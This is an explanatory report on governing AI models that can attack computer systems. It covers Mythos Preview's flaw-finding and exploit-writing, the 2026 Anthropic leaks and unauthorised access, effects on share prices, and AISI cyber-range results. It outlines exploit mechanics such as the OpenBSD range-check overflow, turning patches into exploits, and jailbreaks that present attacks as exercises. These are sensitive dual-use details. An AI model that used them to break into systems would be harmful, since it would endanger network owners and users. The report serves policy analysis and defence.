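# Governing AI models that can attack computer systems: why security experts ask for rules, who could enforce them, and what current standards miss

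## What is a cyber-capable AI model, and where can rules act on it?

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose AI model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, with little human help. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, made by the US company Anthropic. The public first heard of it through an accidental leak in March 2026, and in April Anthropic gave selected organisations access instead of releasing it publicly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill at attack to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy; Anthropic had not set out to train a hacking tool. If this explanation is right, any developer that improves its models' programming should expect them to get better at breaking into computers as well.

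### Model, weights and harness

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text and code. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet, so either company can block a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and so gives up that control.

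By itself, a model only turns input into output. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, receive the result and act again. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple one. It started an isolated container with no internet access, containing a program and its source code, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and produced either nothing or a bug report with a demonstration exploit. To keep multiple copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. They then assigned each copy a different file, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy read the reports and filtered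 out the trivial ones.

How much a model can do depends partly on its harness. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began offering a harness of its own to qualifying customers' security teams in May 2026 so that they could get more out of models already on general sale. A test with a poor harness can therefore understate what the same model can do with a better one.

### The life of a flaw

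*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. These phases assume that the finder is honest. Mythos Preview's discovery of a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, is an example of the first phase.

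In 1998 OpenBSD's programmers added a feature to their version of TCP, a basic protocol of the internet. It lets a receiving computer report which ranges of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless, but an attacker could report a range that started about two billion positions away from the real data. At that distance the arithmetic overflows, and two comparisons that should never both be true are both true. The system then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashes.

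Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw with no human help after the first prompt. The discovery came from a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

The next step is to write an exploit. For the OpenBSD flaw, the exploit is network traffic that crashes the machine each time the attacker sends it. Taking control of a computer is usually harder, because the attacker may have to combine several flaws. This skill worried Anthropic's testers most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview turned single flaws into building blocks and joined them into complete attacks. Writing exploits has since become cheap. In November 2026 an OpenAI system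 wrote 948 working exploits for Linux in a 30-hour run that cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Each of them raises a user's privileges on a machine the attacker can already access.

An honest person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and waits. By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Until the maker issues a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. After that it becomes an "n-day", the term used in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Attackers then have to look for systems whose owners have not updated.

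Here people still do most of the work, and they have fallen behind. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and the numbers on November 2, 2026 were these:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
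| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. The patch count is probably somewhat low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and have had little time to act on the newest reports. Even so, they had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the backlog for the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including that of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

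Models can both report flaws and write patches for them, and patching goes faster when a company is fixing its own code. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The makers of wolfSSL have fixed the library, but the fix still has to reach the devices. Organisations have become slower at installing fixes. The Center for Internet Security cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which the average time to fully resolve a critical flaw rose in a year from 32 days to 43.

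A patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw it fixes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published as code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Criminals and spies have had the same idea. In November 2026, Google uncovered an AI framework built to analyse patches and generate exploits from them, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Private disclosure stops working if attackers can find flaws from hints like this.

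It is less clear how much harm this has already caused. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. But those breaches date from 2025, before Mythos Preview, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers attributed the rise more to slow patching than to AI. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant also did not regard 2025's breaches as the direct result of AI, although its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks often came before the patch. 2026 is likely to be different. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who now use groups of AI agents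 to speed up multi-stage break-ins.

### Dual use

Knowing that OpenBSD never checks the start of the range lets a maintainer add the check, but it also lets an attacker send a range that exploits the missing check. Security specialists call such knowledge, and the tools that produce it, dual-use.

In a case from May 2026, criminals used AI to build an exploit for a popular computer administration tool before a patch existed. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, and the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Google learned of the flaw and told the tool's maker, who issued a patch, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The criminals' own mistakes had probably already spoiled the attack.

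Carlini and colleagues expect AI models that can attack computer systems to help defenders more than attackers in the end. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that feeds software random input and watches for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them heavily. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves the exploit to a human expert, whereas the new models write the exploit too. An attacker also needs only one working exploit and one neglected machine, while the defender has to complete every phase, up to installing the patch on the last machine. Carlini and colleagues expect that the transition may be "tumultuous" and that attackers could have the advantage during it if AI companies release models carelessly. Some new tools address the defender's slowest step, installing patches. OpenAI and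 the network company Cisco have released software that shields a running Linux system from an exploit before anyone installs the patch, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026).

The skills a model needs to repair code also help it attack code, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones. Developers instead try to control how the model is used. Among other safeguards, they train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds each account. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting an attack as an exercise. The safeguards can also block honest users, because a request to test a server does not prove who owns it. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply to work without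 some of these safeguards.

### Two meanings of "governance"

People who call for better governance of AI and cybersecurity may have either of two quite different things in mind.

Rules can apply to those who build and release models. Governments set some of these rules, and the companies set others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says each member has published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model crosses Amazon's threshold, for example, if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Companies are supposed to add stronger safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold. The Forum concedes that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave much to each company's judgement.

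The other meaning is older and concerns how any organisation manages its own exposure to attack, including what the board knows, how fast staff install patches, and which suppliers can reach the network. Lawyers and regulators who address company directors usually mean this. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing for executives, is an example. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator has likewise told the firms it supervises to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. Suppliers are part of an organisation's exposure because 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data involved a third party.

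Neither kind of governance can replace the other. A hospital's board has no say in whether a company abroad publishes a model's weights, and an AI developer cannot install patches on the hospital's servers.

### Where rules can act

A government or a company could set rules at seven points between the training of a model and the repair of the last vulnerable computer.

- Security of the developer's own systems. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or account checks, so a rule can set a minimum standard for protecting them.
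- Testing before release. Outsiders, often a government body, can examine a model before the public gets it. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.
- Who gets access. A developer can sell a model to everyone, or restrict it to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners.
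- Monitoring of use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for signs of an attack and cut off the customer. It cannot do this for weights that people have downloaded.
- Incident reporting. A rule can oblige companies to tell the authorities about a break-in or a serious misuse of a model. Wiley Rein's lawyers stress that this is separate from reporting a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.
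- Disclosure and patching of flaws. The US government runs a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, called Gold Eagle, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes participation as voluntary. Patching rules can be stricter: US federal agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, about 1% of the total, according to Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days for top AI-era cyber flaws*.
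- Liability. The law can decide who pays for the damage: the attacker, the developer of the model, the maker of the flawed software or the organisation that did not patch. A US statute of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, which is a much narrower matter, and in September 2026 it was due to expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

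## What leaked in 2026, and why did share prices fall?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic lost control of three things it meant to keep private: a store of unpublished documents, the source code of a popular programming tool, and access to Mythos Preview. No report of these incidents mentions stolen weights. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply the day after the first incident became public. The fall is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was, because the same shares made record monthly gains in May, when the model was no less capable.

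### The three incidents

The first leak came from a setting in the software behind Anthropic's website. Staff uploaded drafts, images and other files to a central store that made every file public unless someone marked it private, and some were never marked. In the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) explained that the store required no login, so anyone who knew how to query it could retrieve the files. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the store for Fortune, found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. Many were leftover banners and logos, but others included plans for a retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic closed the store on March 26 after Fortune alerted it, and Fortune published the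 story that evening.

In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could keep up, so it planned to give defenders early access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quotes no test scores from the draft, only the claim that they were "dramatically higher" than those of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers. It blamed the leak on human error and said that the files had nothing to do with its AI systems, core infrastructure or customer data.

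Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Developers download Claude Code from NPM, a site for sharing software. Anthropic normally uploads only the finished program there, but this time it included the original code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak contained the harness but not the model's weights, so a competitor could copy the harness's design but would not get the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, still considers this leak potentially more damaging than the first. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Fortune that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It had made a similar mistake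 with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

Only the third incident let outsiders use the model. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Bloomberg's source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They reportedly avoided hacking tasks to keep from attracting attention. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's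 systems, and that it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The group had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access by shutting the account, but only once it knew about the access. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks later. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies Anthropic had chosen. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, which is a guess, but one that is hard to rule out if hobbyists got in on the first day.

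### Four bad days for cybersecurity shares

Cybersecurity shares began to fall before anyone outside Anthropic and its early customers had heard of Mythos. On Friday, February 20, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for a person to review. Security shares fell that day and the following Monday. They fell again on March 27, the day after Fortune's story, and on April 9, two days after Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview. The table shows the price changes for three large security companies and, for each day, a broader index or exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is a basket of shares that investors can trade like a single share.

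| Date | Fund or index | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Global X Cybersecurity ETF: −4.9% | −7.3% | −1.1% | −4.3% |
| February 23 | iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF: −5% | about −11% | −3% | about −11% |
| March 27 | iShares Cybersecurity ETF: −4.5% | about −6% | about −6% | about −6% |
| April 9 | S&P 500 Software and Services Index: −2.6% | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% |

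The company figures for February 20 measure the change from opening to closing price and come from Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*. The fund's fall that day comes from Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026). For February 23, the company figures come from Singh's *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch* (2026), and the fund's figure comes from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). The March figures are CNBC's, as relayed by Circlo. The closing prices for April 9 come from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, and the index figure comes from Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026).

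Some smaller companies did worse. JFrog, whose products check software components, lost almost a quarter of its value on February 20. Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, was down 8.3% on the morning of March 27, according to Sharecast News (2026). Software shares in general were in a long decline during this period. By April 9 the software index had lost 25.5% since the start of the year, because investors feared that AI would take over the work that software companies charge for.

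### How much of a fall belongs to the news?

Part of the fall on March 27 had nothing to do with Anthropic. US shares were ending their worst week since the start of the Iran war, and oil prices were rising, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.7% that day. A simple way to estimate the part specific to cybersecurity is to subtract the market's change from the fund's:

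−4.5% − (−1.7%) = −2.8 percentage points

The Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies, lost 2.1%, and the fund fell 2.4 points more than that. Depending on the index, the general fall in shares was 38% to 47% as large as the fund's, and the remaining 2.4 to 2.8 points need some other explanation.

This method assumes that the fund normally moves one for one with the market. Economists who study how prices react to news usually estimate the relationship from past data first, and then calculate what they call the abnormal return:

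abnormal return = fund's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β is how far the fund usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual drift. Technology funds often swing more than the market. If, for illustration, this fund's β were 1.5 and its α zero, the S&P 500's fall would account for 2.55 points and leave 1.95 unexplained. Using the Nasdaq instead would leave 1.35 points. Whether a remainder of that size is unusual depends on how much the fund moves on an ordinary day, which can't be determined from a single day's figures.

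Even a precise remainder would not identify the cause, since it includes everything else that affected security companies that day. On April 9 the broad market rose, so the whole fall was specific to software and security shares. But Investing.com's *Software stocks selloff* (2026) also mentions a new AI model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and comments by the short seller Michael Burry about competitive threats. Catenaa (2026) mentions a downgrade by the brokerage BTIG alongside Zscaler's fall. The timing also complicates the link to Anthropic's announcement, which came on Tuesday, while the shares fell on Thursday. Reuters attributes the delay to hopes of a ceasefire with Iran, which lifted the market on Wednesday. That may well be right, although such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

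The February fall in share prices also had more than one possible cause. Palo Alto Networks published a weak quarterly report in the same week that Claude Code Security launched, and Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of the company's fall to that report.

### What were investors afraid of?

Investors may have expected AI to replace the products that security companies sell. The February figures partly support this, since JFrog's shares fell furthest and its products are close to what Claude Code Security does. Forrester, a research firm, considers the threat to code-scanning companies real, more because of price than quality. It argues that an AI company can add scanning to a subscription that customers already pay for, so the scanning only has to be good enough. Bank of America's analysts likewise saw a challenge mainly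 to code-scanning companies such as JFrog and GitLab.

But shares also fell at companies that do quite different work, such as CrowdStrike, which detects intruders on running computers, and Okta, which manages logins. Forrester calls their losses "sentiment contagion". The bank Berenberg similarly called the wider sell-off over the March leak "harsh". It thought the news was bad for Tenable and two other companies that manage vulnerabilities, but estimated that tools that help developers write secure code make up only about 1.2% of the security market.

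The investment bank Stephens thought investors had misunderstood the leaked draft. It read the draft's mention of "cyber capabilities" as a warning about attacks that had little to do with replacing security products. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) quotes the bank calling AI a "cyber threat accelerant". If attacks become more frequent, companies should spend more on defence, and security shares should rise. The fall suggests that most sellers either disagreed with Stephens or expected worse attacks but doubted that existing products could stop them. A more dangerous model could push these shares up or down, so their price is a poor measure of danger.

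Investors may also have been reacting to a story they could not check. On March 27 they had a leaked draft of an announcement and a spokesperson's confirmation that the model existed. Berenberg expected "incremental" advances and pointed out that the functions being discussed were not new in principle. A month earlier, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, had called the selling "panic-driven, narrative-led".

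Share prices offer a rough check on whether the news permanently lowered what investors expected security companies to earn. If each piece of news had done so, the losses should have accumulated. CrowdStrike's four falls in the table compound to about 28%, but it closed at $394.68 on April 9, only 6% below its opening price on February 20, so it had regained most of its losses by then. Palo Alto Networks was 11% higher than before the first fall, while Zscaler was 27% lower and had recovered almost nothing. This pattern fits a short-lived panic about CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and a lasting change of opinion about Zscaler, though analysts disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler.

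The rebound in May was much larger. By May 21 the Global X Cybersecurity ETF had gained 26.1% since the start of the month, its largest monthly gain since its 2019 launch, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). CrowdStrike had gained 46%. Even Tenable and Rapid7, two of the companies Berenberg had thought were at risk, were up 22% and 24%. Benzinga attributes the gains to customers spending more on defence in response to the new threat, as Stephens had predicted.

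The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the rally suggests. Benzinga's main example is Fortinet, which reported first-quarter revenue of $1.85 billion when analysts had expected $1.73 billion. But the quarter ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fortinet's managers attributed their raised forecast to the construction of AI data centres. Global X, which has a financial interest because it sells the fund, argued that AI had cost security companies little revenue and that their earnings had kept growing while their shares fell. If so, the shares may have rallied simply because they had become cheap.

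### Bitcoin in December

Bitcoin looks like a better test, because its value depends directly on cryptography. Anyone who could work out a wallet's private key from its public key could spend the coins in it. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and rumours spread on social media that AI had broken widely used encryption. Bitcoin fell to about $41,400, then recovered to $44,600 after Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that the weaknesses their unreleased models had found were not an immediate threat to the public. It was still down about 25% for the week, according to *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

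There is no public evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography. The fear has some basis, though. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about two million bitcoins sit in wallets whose public keys are already visible. Borrowed money made the fall worse. Exchanges closed out more than $4.48 billion of cryptocurrency bets in 24 hours, mostly on rising prices, and such forced sales push prices down further. Bitcoin was also weak before the rumours began. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, puts its loss since early September at over 40%.

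Subtracting the market's move is misleading here because the same fear probably pulled down other cryptocurrencies, which rely on similar cryptography. The CoinDesk 20, an index of leading cryptocurrencies, fell about 22% in the same week. That leaves a fall of only three percentage points specific to Bitcoin, which probably understates the effect of the news. The March calculation could have the same flaw on a smaller scale if worries about Anthropic also contributed to the Nasdaq's fall.

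### What prices can say about danger

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so the falls are decent evidence that investors took Anthropic seriously, as a competitor or at least as a source of uncertainty. They are very weak evidence about the chance that someone will use such a model to shut down a hospital, because the hospital and its patients, not CrowdStrike's shareholders, would bear most of that loss. Bitcoin's price is more closely tied to the danger, but in December it reflected traders' fears about discoveries whose details nobody had published.

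In both cases people had to act on claims they could not verify. Anthropic sells the model it describes as dangerous, so its warning also advertises the model's abilities. Sam Altman, head of rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman has a commercial interest in saying so, but people without one had doubts too. Lindner thought defenders should prepare for AI attacks in any case, but could not tell how much of the supposed danger was hype.

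The third incident strengthened the complaint. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) argues that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims and letting strangers use it from the first day was a colossal failure, or the access was no big deal and the company had exaggerated. This overlooks the possibility that the model is dangerous but these particular strangers just wanted to try it. In that case Anthropic was lucky, and its security still failed. Outsiders could not tell which of these explanations was true.

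More openness is only a partial remedy. In December, neither the companies nor the US government identified the affected cryptographic systems, with good reason, because the details could help attackers. But withholding them allowed rumours to spread. The investor Martin Shkreli spread a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the relevant mathematics, and two senior OpenAI researchers had to deny it. Tangermann cites the news site Axios on a "growing cry wolf problem" in the AI industry.

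A company in this position cannot publish its evidence without helping attackers, but without that evidence the public cannot tell a warning from marketing. An independent body could address this by examining the evidence in confidence and saying publicly whether the claim holds up. When the shares fell on March 27, investors had only Anthropic's word. By late April, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, reportedly had access to Mythos Preview.

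## How capable are these models at attack, and how is that measured?

The strongest AI models can now take over a small simulated company network without human help, even when its builders followed good security practice and left no deliberate way in. It is less certain that they could do so with a security team watching, because the main public tests have not included one.

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the current best). AISI does not sell models, so its results avoid one objection to Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, that the company has a commercial interest in them.

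### What a cyber range measures

In AISI's simpler hacking tests, called "capture-the-flag" tasks, the model must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to get from an ordinary machine to the ones that matter, which can take dozens of actions on several computers.

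A cyber range tests the whole sequence. It is a simulated network with vulnerabilities placed so that exploiting one opens the way to the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and a model must get through all 32 to complete the range. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours.

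Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18, so most of the difference between the two models comes from the three completed attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval).

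The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company network because it has no active defenders, lacks security tools that companies often have, and has no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might end the attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has given it access to the network.

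A model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one, but success on an easy range does not show whether a model could overcome defences. For this reason, AISI was already planning ranges with stronger defences by April.

### From April to December

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems. With only ten attempts each, the higher score on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A test result may therefore not hold for a later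 version of a model with the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so by May Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could finish this range.

AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by this factor:

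growth = 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the faster trend, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without that limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

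The newest result comes from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional firm with confidential commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. Most importantly, it has no planned chain of vulnerabilities, so AISI could not count steps. The models had network access but no login for the firm's systems, and AISI told them only the goal of recovering a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account.

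On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run. A third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. All three models came out between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so the models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in a few months at most.

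| Reported | Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
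| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

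AISI qualified this result in many ways. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused the task. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A wrongly configured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into other machines, as they should have had to do. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' networks, though not necessarily easier to attack. However, AISI points out that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

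*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model succeeded at every simple network attack and every simple task in finding and exploiting flaws, but evaded detection only 52% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 51%, so the skill that matters most against live defenders had barely improved. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened" targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, since the two organisations tested against different systems and "hardened" has no agreed definition.

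NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post published the same day as AISI's result, says that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it does not regard the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

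AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. If building a range takes longer than building a model that can solve it, governments will often have only tests that are already too easy.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Taking over a range requires several skills, and a model may improve at one more than another. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, treats finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them as separate skills.

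There is strong evidence that these models have become better at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks. The index does not independently confirm AISI's findings, because it includes The Last Ones, which contributed a good deal to Mythos Preview's lead.

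Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, including companies that Anthropic had given access to the model. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But these organisations were spending far more on the search, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

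cURL offers a better comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and cURL's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than the earlier tools. This is only one heavily checked program, but the result suggests that the large numbers of new flaws reflect a larger search as well as a better model. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal, because human reviewers are the bottleneck.

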